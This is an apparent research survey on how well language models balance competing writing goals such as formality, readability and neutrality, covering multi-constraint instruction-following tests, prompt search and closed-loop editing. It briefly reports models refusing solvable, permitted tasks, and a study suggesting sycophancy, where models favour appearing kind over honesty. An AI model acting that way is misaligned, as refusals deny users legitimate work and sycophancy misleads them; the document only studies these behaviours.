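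One request was to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read. The untrained model raised the average word length from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which adds about seven school grades to the reading level. The trained model raised it only to 1.4 syllables and cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, so the post became more formal and slightly easier to read.

Another rewrite was less successful. When asked to make a news report less formal, the trained model used phrases such as "totally getting roasted" and padded the sentences from an average of 23 words to 33. The reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6, though few readers would find such slang two or three grades harder. To check the formulas, the team had a language model judge whether the original or the rewrite had more of a given property. Its judgments matched the formulas' in 84% of cases for length, 73% for difficulty and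 formality, and 67% for vocabulary variety.

### Two qualities at five levels

*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested qualities closer to those an editor might request. It paired humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness, because the two qualities in each pair should in principle be independent. Each quality had five levels, from 0 (absent) to 4 (as strong as possible). The models had to argue for a claim, continue a story or turn structured data into prose, with 75 test cases for each task.

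For each case, a model wrote five texts, one at each requested level of a quality. GPT-4.1 then judged which text in every pair had more of the quality, seeing each pair in both orders. The team ranked the texts by these judgments and calculated the rank correlation with the requested levels. For five texts without ties, the correlation equals 1 minus the sum of the squared differences in rank divided by 20. A perfect order gives 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.9, and random orders average 0.

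The team first ran this test with one quality in the prompt. They then added a second quality, held it at one level while they varied the first across all five, and repeated this for each level of the second. The table shows the rank correlations for one quality alone and with the other added, averaged over the three tasks.

| Quality | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.77 → 0.39 | 0.95 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.87 |
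| Persuasiveness | 0.83 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.81 | 0.96 → 0.86 |
| Clarity | 0.21 → 0.01 | 0.53 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 0.59 |
| Politeness | 0.78 → 0.64 | 0.97 → 0.83 | 0.94 → 0.87 |
| Formality | 0.88 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.94 |
| Assertiveness | 0.69 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.85 | 0.94 → 0.87 |

Llama's results fit the paper's title much better than Qwen's do. Llama's correlation for humour fell by about half when the prompt also set a level of persuasiveness. For every quality except clarity, Qwen's correlations fell by 0.10 or less and Gemma's by 0.17 or less. Most results were a little worse when the level of the added quality varied at random from text to text.

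The models controlled clarity poorly even when the prompt asked for nothing else. In arguments, Llama's correlation for clarity was −0.02 before the prompt mentioned politeness, so Llama had no control over clarity for the second request to weaken. Gemma scored 0.92 for clarity in stories but only 0.15 in prose based on structured data. One possible explanation is that developers train chat models to write clearly, so the models rarely write unclearly on purpose and the judge has few differences to rank.

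The averages also don't show the levels at which interference happens. When Gemma turned data into prose, its correlation for assertiveness was 0.87 with formality at level 3 but only 0.28 with formality at level 0. Its correlation for politeness was 0.94 with clarity at level 4 and 0.42 with clarity at level 0. An editor who tried a prompt at only one setting could easily miss this problem.

Model size mattered here too. In arguments, adding formality to the prompt cut the correlation for assertiveness from 0.88 to 0.43 in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, but only from 0.99 to 0.90 in the 12-billion-parameter version. Labroo and colleagues acknowledge that still larger models may behave differently.

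Rank correlation is a lenient test, however. Five texts with formality scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54 would get a perfect 1, even though a reader would hardly notice the difference. High correlations therefore show that a model can put the levels in the right order, but not that the steps between them are the right size. The team also deliberately avoided qualities that conflict, so a pair such as engagement and neutrality could well be harder to set together.

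### Being informative or being kind

Researchers can also use a model's choices to estimate what weights on competing goals would explain them. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for the conflict between honesty and kindness. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks a knowledgeable friend how it tastes. The prompt gives the friend's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the language model chooses which of eight phrases, such as "not amazing", the friend would say.

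The analysis uses a "cognitive model", a mathematical description that psychologists developed to explain how people choose polite phrases. It gives each phrase a score for each of three goals:

- The informational score is the logarithm of the probability that a listener would infer the true rating.
- The social score is the rating that a listener would infer on average, since people like to hear that their cake is good.
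- The presentational score measures how well the phrase makes the speaker appear to have a chosen balance of honesty and kindness.

The probability of choosing a phrase is proportional to exp(α × weighted sum), where α sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. The formula resembles the tilted distribution that fine-tuning aims for, but here the researchers know the choices and infer the weights from them.

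As a simplified example, suppose a speaker who values both information and kindness must describe a one-star cake as either "terrible" or "not amazing". Listeners would have an 82% chance of inferring the true rating from "terrible" and a 30% chance from "not amazing". The logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.2 and −1.2, so "terrible" scores 1.0 higher on information. If listeners would infer an average of 1.2 stars from "terrible" and 2.4 from "not amazing", "terrible" scores 1.2 lower on kindness. With α at 1, a weight of w on information and 1 − w on kindness, the chance of choosing "terrible" is 1 / (1 + e^−(w − 1.2(1 − w))). A speaker who chooses it half the time therefore has a w of about 0.55, compared with 0.93 for one who chooses it 70% of the time and 0.16 for one who chooses it 30% of the time. The real analysis applies the same reasoning to all eight phrases and five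 ratings, and estimates α and the weights together.

It also estimates φ, the balance the speaker wants to appear to have, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. In an earlier experiment with people, φ was 0.49 when they were trying to be informative, 0.37 when trying to be kind and 0.36 when trying to be both. Murthy and colleagues gave similar goals to models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025. The models' φ shifted much further than people's, rising sharply when the goal was to be informative and falling sharply when it was to be kind. When the goal was to be both, the result was more balanced.

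So prompts can shift a trade-off, and the greater risk in this experiment was shifting it too far. This doesn't contradict the flat results for ChatGPT's news rewrites, because the prompts about cakes named a priority in words and gave no numbers. Two of the three also told the model to pursue one goal "rather than" the other, which encourages a large shift. The comparison with people is approximate because the original experiment used a different rating scale.

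When the prompt asked for kindness, the presentational weight rose most and the weight on information fell. The models' choices fitted a speaker who wanted to appear kind better than one who cared how the listener felt. Murthy and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth.

Models also differ in their default balance. Versions that reason before answering leaned further toward information, with a φ about 0.2 higher than versions that don't. The team also fine-tuned two open models of about 7 billion parameters, using two preference datasets and two training methods. The starting model appeared to affect the final weights more than the data or the method did. A prompt that gives a good balance with one model may therefore need adjusting for another. But choosing among eight phrases is much simpler than writing an article,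 and the team had trouble extending the method to open-ended text.

### Direction and degree in newer models

There is strong evidence that prompts can push even small models toward a chosen quality. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, prompting them with one concept at a time. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency, and the paper combines the ratings into one score. Gemma 2 9B scored about 3 whether the prompt asked for a broad quality such as enthusiasm, a way of expressing it such as celebratory emphasis, or a specific word such as "hooray". Without the extra prompt, it averaged 0.81. Scores fell sharply at finer levels of detail with methods that change the model's internal activity. However, none of the prompts asked for a particular amount of a quality.

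Words of degree, such as "very", can have little effect. In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write stories with positive, neutral and negative endings, with and without "very" in the prompt. They scored the endings with VADER, a rule-based sentiment measure. Adding "very" made little difference, the endings leaned positive even when the prompt asked for negative ones, and few reached either extreme. This was a small test of a small model from 2024, and VADER can miss implied emotion.

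In a larger test, Masoudian and colleagues had models replace one sentence in a text with a new one that had a specified sentiment score between −1 and 1. For stories, the correlation between requested and measured scores was 0.15 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.65 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.79 for OSS-120B. Larger models generally matched the requested score much better, but OSS-120B still missed by 0.30 on average, which is 15% of the scale. Fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on labelled stories cut its average error from 0.56 to 0.21. The fine-tuned model had an advantage because its labels came from VADER, a sentiment-scoring tool, while the prompted models had to infer what a score such as −0.4 meant.

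Nobody appears to have repeated the tests by Chang or Labroo on the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), which covers length and reading level in small, fast commercial models from 2025. Of 38 texts from each model, 12 from gpt-5-mini, 12 from gemini-3-flash and 8 from grok-4.1-fast counted as meeting both targets. The lengths were off by only 7% to 12% on average, so reading level probably caused most of the misses.

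The leading models are much more capable than any of these and are probably better at judging amounts. Miscalibration fell as the Llama models grew, and Cheng and colleagues saw the same trend for formality in *GenCtrl*. It is harder to predict whether the leading models keep properties separate. The best models in the Labroo study handled pairs of qualities that don't conflict well, but in the Chang study, which also measured properties that were supposed to stay the same, side effects hardly fell as models improved.

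## Stress tests: more instructions, different wording and longer conversations

A newspaper's system prompt would rarely contain only a trade-off. It might also set a length, a reading level and a list of phrases to avoid. It would have to work on thousands of articles and keep working after the model is updated. Most tests of these conditions use constraints, which a text either meets or fails, such as "exactly five sentences". Models that can meet any one constraint often fail to meet eight at once. Rewording the prompt, continuing the conversation or switching to a new version of the model can also change the result.

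### The arithmetic of joint success

If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, independently of whether it meets the others, its chance of meeting all n constraints is 0.95ⁿ.

| Constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting all of them | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

To meet all ten constraints 90% of the time, the model would have to meet each of them about 99% of the time.

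If failures on different constraints aren't independent, the share of texts that meet all ten could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It would be 50% if no text failed more than one constraint, because the ten 5% failure rates would add up, and 95% if the same texts failed all ten. The calculation also assumes that the model still meets each constraint 95% of the time as the list grows.

### From one constraint to twelve

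*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints. The 36 types of constraint included an exact number of sentences, a forbidden word and a ban on using any word twice. A program discarded combinations it identified as impossible, and other programs made 369,753 pass-or-fail checks without a judge model.

Averaged over the models, the share of texts that met every constraint fell from 71% with one constraint to 6% with eight and about 1% with twelve. The pass rate for individual constraints fell more slowly. With k constraints it was close to 72% × 0.922^(k−1), which gives 41% for eight and 29% for twelve. The table shows individual pass rates for six of the models, and the number of constraints at which fewer than half of each model's texts met them all.

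| Model | 1 constraint | 5 | 8 | 12 | Joint success falls below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 90% | 80% | 53% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 79% | 80% | 66% | 37% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 51% | 30% | 18% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80% | 70% | 50% | 24% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 47% | 23% | 15% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 49% | 43% | 37% | 2 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% at three constraints or fewer. But output limits and refusals caused some of the low scores. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens per answer, and raising the limit to 16,384 lifted Claude 4.7 Opus from tenth place to second. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to attempt about half of the solvable tasks they failed.

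Pass rates fell most for constraints on the structure of a text. Relative to their starting level, they fell about twice as fast as pass rates for constraints on particular words. Models always wrote the right number of sentences when that was the only constraint, but did so only 54% of the time across all list lengths. They avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 90% of the time across all list lengths. The pass rates that fell fastest were generally for constraints that models narrowly missed, because these required attention throughout the text. Neutrality is probably more like these constraints, since one loaded phrase can spoil an otherwise neutral article.

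Rearranging the constraints didn't help. When Vasileva put them in random order, the correlation between a constraint's position and its pass rate averaged 0.03. Telling three of the models to plan before writing made no consistent difference either. Vasileva attributes this to failures being nearly independent, so that joint success depends mainly on how reliably the model meets each constraint.

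### Testing the assumption of independence

Older data fit the independence formula well. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten compatible instructions about features such as length, punctuation and required words. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, when given ten instructions, followed each one 85% of the time. If it followed each instruction independently, it would follow all ten 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, of the time. It actually did so 21% of the time.

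That result came from checking the texts with a program. When Harada and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge model instead, the measured rate of joint success was 66%. An editor who relies on a judge model to check a long list of rules could greatly overestimate how often texts follow them all.

Assuming that constraints fail independently underestimates joint success in Vasileva's data. With six constraints, GPT-5.5 met each one 86% of the time. Under independence, it would have met all six 40% of the time, but it did so at least 50% of the time. For Claude 4.7 Opus with five constraints, the same assumption predicts 33%, and the actual figure was also at least 50%. Failures tend to occur together, partly because some prompts contain easier constraints than others. Several constraints can also depend on the same feature, so a text with the wrong number of sentences may fail two or three at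 once. The average correlation between pairs of constraints was only 0.067, but weak correlations add up because eight constraints form 28 pairs.

The assumption that pass rates stay constant is less accurate. If GPT-5.5 had kept its single-constraint pass rate of 98.4%, independence would predict that it satisfies all ten constraints 85% of the time. With ten constraints, its actual per-constraint rate was 68.2%, which lowers the prediction to 2%. Most of the drop therefore comes from the model becoming less reliable on each constraint, and much less of it comes from multiplying many high probabilities.

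### More rules or a harder task

Kutomanov objects that such tests confuse the number of instructions with the difficulty of the task. All the constraints apply to the same text, so each new one leaves fewer acceptable ways to meet the others. In the work by Harada and colleagues, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. This result can't show how much of the drop came from having to remember more rules.

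Kutomanov's alternative uses rules that can't interfere with each other. The model receives a meaningless list of words and a table of rules for replacing particular words with others. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, or 18 or 19 if every word in the list needed replacing. This is much better than the results for twelve constraints on an essay, even though the model is older and weaker, so interactions between constraints probably cause much of the difficulty with essays. But replacing a word is far simpler than meeting most of the essay constraints, and getting 95% of replacements right still leaves errors in many answers.

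GPT-4o mini also made more errors later in its answers. Its accuracy was stable up to a certain point, after which each doubling of a word's position in the answer cut the odds of a correct replacement by a factor of about 14. A model may therefore start a long article well but follow its instructions less closely as it goes on.

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on constraints that a business might set. They asked for marketing emails, reviews, memos and FAQ entries with up to 20 constraints on matters such as tone, readability, keywords and unsupported claims. The models mostly followed fewer of the constraints once there were more than 15. Between 7 and 15, the results fluctuated and seemed to depend more on which constraints were in the prompt.

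All seven models used the requested tone at least 99% of the time, but a response needed only 5 out of 10 from the judge model to pass. When the models had to keep a readability score within a required range, they succeeded 42% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. This difference fits the earlier finding that models are better at changing text in the requested direction than by the requested amount.

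### Why constraints are only indirect evidence about trade-offs

Vasileva and Harada both tried to combine only constraints that a single text could satisfy, so a good enough model could score 100%. Competing objectives have no such perfect answer. The model has to trade one off against another, which these tests don't require. GPT-5.5 can usually meet six constraints, but that doesn't mean it can balance six objectives, and the 50% thresholds don't set an upper limit on how many objectives a model can balance.

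If two constraints competed, success on one would make failure on the other more likely, and their correlation would be negative. Only one of the 601 pairs that Vasileva analysed had a correlation below −0.05. Vasileva interprets a negative correlation as a sign that two constraints work well together, but a positive correlation raises the chance of meeting both. The near-absence of negative correlations mostly confirms that the constraints were compatible.

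Purpura and colleagues found one pair of instructions that resembles a trade-off. When a prompt required both simple language and certain keywords, responses that met one requirement were more likely to fail the other, with correlations of −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.32 for Mixtral. Keywords can be long or technical, which lowers the readability score.

Vasileva also tested contradictory constraints. When a prompt required certain words but banned a letter in those words, models included the words in at least 73% of texts and followed the ban in at most 7%. When a prompt both required and banned digits, models usually followed the ban. The prompts didn't rank the constraints. These results suggest that models have default priorities, which could affect a trade-off if the prompt leaves the balance unclear. They don't show that models would abandon one of two competing objectives, because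 pass-or-fail rules leave little room for compromise.

An editor could convert a trade-off into constraints by setting minimum scores, such as 7 out of 10 for both engagement and neutrality. The joint-success arithmetic would then apply, but the model might be unable to meet both minimums. In the first worked example, draft B scored 7 on both, but no draft scored 8 on both. Minimum scores also don't specify how the model should balance the two goals once it has met both minimums.

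### Wording and format

In 2023 and 2024, several groups reported that small changes to a prompt's format could greatly change a model's test scores. In one case, numbering the answer options instead of lettering them reversed the ranking of four open models on a set of multiple-choice questions.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this effect comes from the scoring. Older methods looked for an exact string of text or compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so they often rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. The team tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 with 12 versions of each prompt. With the older scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on one set of questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge model compared the meaning of each answer with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to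 0.5 points.

This is good evidence that average scores are more stable than earlier work suggested. Individual answers are less stable than the averages. When people judged a sample of the answers as correct or incorrect, they gave the same verdict for all 12 versions of the prompt on only 73% of questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the share was 52%. Two rewrites of an article could also differ a great deal without either being wrong.

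Judge models are also sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that when a judge replaces rigid scoring, it is still unknown how much its verdicts depend on its instructions. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini received two sets of instructions with the same meaning and preferred the same answer under both on only eight of ten questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. So a change in measured neutrality could come from rewording the judge's prompt, even if the articles stay the same.

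Models are also sensitive to changes in the prompt when programs check the answers. Dong and colleagues, whose work Kutomanov reviews, gave a model credit only if it succeeded on every one of several similar versions of a task. Some versions were paraphrases, while others restructured a constraint or added a distraction. Scores were up to 61.8% lower than on the usual test. GPT-5, the most robust model, scored 18.3% lower. Part of the drop would occur even if the wording made no difference, because a model with an independent 95% chance of success on each of four versions would pass all four only 81% of the time.

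The format and location of rules have less effect than their number. Eliav, whose experiments Kutomanov also reviews, varied the format of a list of 10 to 160 rules and placed it in either the system prompt or the user's message. No format was best for all five models, and the better location depended on the model. With 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one rule, whatever the format or location.

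### Order of instructions

Vasileva found that order had almost no effect, but other studies found clear effects. Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported that putting harder constraints first helped various kinds of models, with performance differing by up to 25%. Purpura and colleagues found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were better at following constraints near the start of the list, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude were better at following those near the end.

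Opposite preferences could partly explain Vasileva's result, because they would cancel out if the analysis combined all 15 models. The way Purpura and colleagues measured position may also exaggerate the advantage of coming first, because only a long list has a nineteenth constraint and models do worse on long lists anyway. List length can't explain the preference for later constraints in Mixtral, Gemini and Claude, so that finding is stronger. No position is best for every model, so an editor could try the trade-off instruction in several positions with the model that will do the work.

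### Repeated attempts

Rerunning a prompt usually produces different text, but often the same failure. Vasileva ran each prompt five times on each of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which is 83% when p is 30%.

By this calculation, five attempts should have raised the success rate by as much as 51 to 54 percentage points. The largest actual gains were 22 to 24 points, even though nearly all the texts were different. Some prompts seem to succeed almost every time and others almost never. Varied wording is therefore weak evidence that a model is trying different balances, and an editor who tests a prompt many times on one article could learn little about how it will work on the next.

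### Longer conversations

Instructions tend to lose their force as a conversation goes on. Three benchmarks that Kutomanov reviews show this in different ways:

- In Multi-IF, each of the second and third turns adds a requirement to those already in force. The share of requirements that o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed fell from 88% in the first turn to 71% in the third.
- In MMMT-IF, requirements accumulate over as many as 20 turns of questions about images. The average for three models fell from 81% to 64%.
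- SEQUOR uses conversations of 50 turns. Compliance fell by more than 11% with a single constraint in force throughout, and by more than 38% with several.

The first two benchmarks add requirements as the conversation gets longer, so they don't separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the number of requirements. SEQUOR does, but its judge model rejected 11.5% of correct answers. These errors could create a decline in scores if they became more frequent as the conversation got longer, but not if their rate stayed constant.

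Much of the problem seems to lie in retrieving the instructions. In MMMT-IF, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22 percentage points. A publisher can avoid most of this problem by starting a new conversation for each article. The problem matters more when an editor revises one article over many turns, or when a chatbot has to keep a balance throughout a long discussion.

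### New versions of a model

A model update can change the results more than any rewording of the prompt. GPT-5.2 dropped below 50% joint success at two constraints, GPT-5.4 Pro at three and GPT-5.5 at seven. Among Anthropic's models, that threshold rose from two for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to six for Claude 4.7 Opus, although Sonnet and Opus are different product lines. The leading models of late 2026 are newer and can probably handle more constraints.

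However, progress is uneven. Across all the possible prompts, GPT-5.4 Pro met 36% of individual constraints, compared with 34% for GPT-5.2, and it did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 with nine or ten constraints. Part of GPT-5.5's improvement came from refusing less often. A prompt that gives the right balance with one version therefore needs retesting after an update, even if the new version is better overall.

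### How far a prompt can shift a persona

A model's usual behaviour also limits how much a prompt can change what the model does. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2025) define prompt steerability as how far prompting can move the distribution of a model's behaviour from its baseline. They tested this with 32 traits, including agreeableness, conscientiousness and political views.

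For each trait, the system prompt listed one or more statements as principles for the model to follow, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work." The model then answered yes or no to whether it would say other statements about the same trait. The team compared its answers with and without the principles.

The steerability index measures how much closer a prompt moves a model to the desired extreme, as a fraction of the distance between the two extremes. As a simplified example, suppose a model normally gives agreeable answers 80% of the time. A prompt meant to make it more agreeable has an index of 0.10 if it raises this to 90%, and a prompt meant to make it less agreeable has an index of 0.50 if it lowers this to 30%. An index of 0 means no change, and a negative index means the model moved away from the desired extreme.

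With one principle in the prompt, Llama 3 8B had an average index of 0.22 towards a trait and 0.56 away from it. The averages were 0.10 and 0.31 for Phi-3 mini, and 0.05 and 0.16 for Granite 7B. On political traits, Llama 3 8B moved 0.17 in one direction and 0.50 in the other. Adding principles usually increased the shift, and larger models were generally easier to steer.

Miehling and colleagues attribute the asymmetry both to the models' baselines and to resistance to change in some directions. The averages alone can't separate these causes. A model that already gives agreeable answers 80% of the time can score at most 0.20 for becoming more agreeable, even with no resistance, but up to 0.80 for becoming less so. Similarly, if a model normally rewrites articles in a nearly neutral style, asking for more neutrality may have much less effect than asking for more engagement.

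The models were small ones from 2024, and yes-or-no answers are only a rough guide to how a model writes. Each statement in the benchmark's dataset relates to a single trait, so the benchmark measures one trait at a time and can't show whether a prompt that shifts one trait also changes the others.

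## Keeping the model unchanged: revision, search, feedback and internal steering

An editor who can't get the right balance from one prompt has several options short of fine-tuning: revising the prompt, using a program to search for better prompts, using a program to check and correct each draft, or altering the model's internal activity as it writes. Checking and correcting drafts has produced the best results so far, because ordinary code tests whether a text meets the target. However, this method requires a trustworthy score for every objective and a target that the model can reach.

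### What a model can produce and what a user can reach

In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) divide the shortfall in a model's output into two gaps. The producibility gap is the difference between the best conceivable output and the best one the model can produce. The steerability gap is the difference between the best output the model can produce and the one the user actually gets. Suppose the best conceivable rewrite of an article would score 9 on an editor's weighted sum, the model's best possible rewrite would score 8, and the rewrite the editor gets by prompting scores 6. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 2, and better prompting can close only the steerability gap.

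To measure that gap separately, the team needed goals that the model could definitely reach, so they asked people to reproduce a model's output by prompting the same model. In the main study, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 images from ten image generators, with five attempts at each.

Other people then rated the results and were dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts. The fifth image was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Poor descriptions were only part of the problem. In 54% of cases, raters thought a user's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made from it.

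Much of the improvement between attempts may also have been luck. When a language model reworded each user's first prompt without seeing the goal or any of the images, it achieved 52% of the users' improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87% with 20 attempts.

A smaller study tested five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each participant saw a news headline and a version that the model had rewritten in a particular style, then tried to get the model to produce that version. Raters were very satisfied with only 17% of the results, and the last attempt was closer to the goal than the first only about half the time. The task was artificially hard because participants couldn't use any word that appeared only in the goal headline. An editor also has more freedom, since many rewrites could strike the right balance. Still, the result is a reason not to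 assume that a few rounds of rewording will bring a text closer to what the editor has in mind.

Vafa and colleagues then tried an alternative to rewording image prompts. After an initial prompt, users repeatedly chose between the current image and two variations, which the program made by randomly changing the numbers from which the generator builds an image. A reinforcement learning algorithm learned from simulated users how large these changes should be.

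In a test with 500 people, this method produced more than twice the average improvement between the first and last images that rewording did. For images based on ordinary captions, similarity to the goal rose by 0.053, against 0.025 for rewording. For geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe, it rose by 0.072, against 0.029. The test used only Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator, and did not cover text. An editor could similarly choose between drafts instead of expressing the balance in words or percentages.

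### Searching for prompts automatically

A program can try far more prompts than a person can, but with several objectives it needs a rule for deciding which prompts are better. In *Pareto Prompt Optimization*, Zhao, Yoon and colleagues (2025) use a rule that doesn't require weighting the objectives. One prompt "dominates" another if its output is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

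The method trains a small language model to write prompts for a second model, whose parameters stay the same. Each round has four steps:

1. The prompt writer produces two prompts for the same input.
2. The second model responds to both, and a program scores the responses on every objective.
3. If one prompt dominates the other, training makes the prompt writer more likely to produce the better one, using an update like the one in DPO.
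4. If neither dominates, training only discourages the prompt writer from strongly favouring one of them.

The last step helps to keep prompts with different balances in use. Without it, the prompts tended to cluster around a few trade-offs.

The rule depends only on which score is higher, so doubling all the neutrality scores would not change any comparison. This avoids the scale problem that affects weighted sums. The search keeps the trained prompt writer rather than a list of winning prompts, and the writer can then produce a varied set of candidates.

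In the main test of text generation, the three objectives were to turn negative restaurant reviews into positive ones, preserve their content, and keep the prompt itself fluent. Methods were compared by hypervolume, the size of the region of score combinations that at least one of a method's prompts matches or beats. The best version of the new method averaged 2,406 over three runs, compared with 1,838 for the best rival, an evolutionary search, and 572 for a search that maximized the sum of the scores. Of 64 prompts from the new method, about 35 were not dominated by any of the others, compared with about 15 for the search that used the sum.

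These are large gains, but the model rewriting the reviews was GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019 and was not trained to follow instructions. An unusual prompt may help current chat models much less. The search also took a lot of computation, requiring about 10 million outputs for this one task.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes inefficient with many objectives, because one prompt rarely dominates another. If scores on different objectives were unrelated, one of two prompts would dominate the other half the time with two objectives, a quarter of the time with three, and only 1 time in 32 with six. Dominance is even rarer when the objectives conflict.

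### A set of prompts is not a control for weights

*MOPrompt* (2025) searches for prompts that are both accurate and short. On a Portuguese sentiment task, it matched the best alternative's 97% accuracy with a prompt 31% shorter. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) distinguishes searching for the prompt that does best on a main objective while meeting limits on the others from searching for the whole Pareto set.

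Neither goal requires the model to understand a weight. Once the search is over, the editor can calculate the weighted sum for each prompt and choose the winner. Suppose three prompts produce articles with these average scores:

| Prompt | Engagement | Neutrality | Wins when the engagement weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | above 0.67 |
| B | 7 | 7 | between 0.40 and 0.67 |
| C | 4 | 9 | below 0.40 |

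An editor who moved from 45/55 to 65/35 would keep using prompt B and see no change. Finer control would require more prompts between A and C. The editor could use A for half the articles and B for the other half, which would give average scores of 8 and 5, but individual articles might not have that balance. The editor would also need to check the averages on new articles and after each model update.

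Such a menu could work well for a publisher that needs only three or four fixed settings. These searches don't test the harder task of responding accurately to any weight.

### Checking and correcting each draft

A search improves the prompt before the model writes, while a closed loop measures each text after the model has written it and uses the result to correct that text. In the formality experiment in *GenCtrl*, the model received its exact error after each attempt but often overshot anyway. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* limits the model to writing and editing and leaves all the decisions to code.

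The task was to move an existing English passage into one of five bands of reading difficulty while preserving its content. The loop works as follows:

1. **Measure.** Code calculates the average of four readability formulas, expressed as a US school grade. If the result is within the target band, the loop stops.
2. **Diagnose.** If not, code decides whether the passage needs different words, different sentence structures or both.
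3. **Edit.** The model makes only those replacements, leaving the rest of the passage alone.
4. **Accept or reject.** Code measures the passage again. It keeps the edit if enough of the original content remains and the passage is either within the band or closer to its centre than before. Otherwise, it discards the edit and tries another kind.

The loop stops after five rounds if it hasn't succeeded.

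Suppose the target is grade 8 to 10 and a passage measures 11.5. Simpler words bring it down to 10.4, which is still too hard but closer to the midpoint, 9, so the code keeps the edit. The next edit overshoots to 7.2, which is 1.8 grades from the midpoint, compared with 1.4 before, so the code discards it. A different edit gives 9.6, which is within the target, so the loop stops.

The content check measures how many of the original names, numbers and keywords remain after an edit. Its score is 0.45 times the share of names and other entities kept, plus 0.35 times the share of numbers, plus 0.20 times the share of keywords. Most edits need at least 0.72 to pass, and some need 0.85. An edit that keeps 90% of the names, 75% of the numbers and 80% of the keywords scores 0.83, so it can pass the 0.72 threshold despite losing a quarter of the numbers.

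Single prompts missed the difficulty band in 68% to 79% of samples. Passages for the two easiest levels were about 2 to 3 grades too easy, and those for the two hardest were about 9 to 12 grades too hard. The closed loop reached the band in 92.5% to 98.8% of 240 runs, with fewer than two rounds of editing on average.

| Model | Single prompt | Closed loop | Average rounds | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
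| gpt-5-mini | 31.6% | 92.5% | 1.78 | 0.92 |
| grok-4.1-fast | 21.1% | 98.8% | 1.74 | 0.93 |
| gemini-3-flash | 31.6% | not tested | – | – |
| deepseek-v3.2 | not tested | 95.0% | 1.68 | 0.92 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the loop's effect. The single prompts had to produce a passage from nothing, while the loop started with an existing one. The loop also keeps editing until the passage reaches the band that defines success, so a high success rate is partly built in. The paper acknowledges both problems. Even so, the low number of rounds shows that the models could make the right kind of edit once code specified it.

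Each accepted passage took about 9,000 to 20,000 tokens, depending on the model, so a thousand passages would take roughly 9 to 20 million. Every new text requires this computation again, whereas fine-tuning moves much of the computation into training.

### What a closed loop needs

A closed loop could apply trade-off weights exactly, even if the model couldn't interpret them. Suppose an article scores 5 for engagement and 7 for neutrality, and an edit changes the scores to 7 and 5. With weights of 70% on engagement and 30% on neutrality, the weighted sum rises from 5.6 to 6.4, so the code would keep the edit. With the weights reversed, the sum falls from 6.4 to 5.6, so the code would reject it. The study didn't test this. It used a target band for difficulty and a minimum score for content, which don't specify how much of one objective to give up for another.

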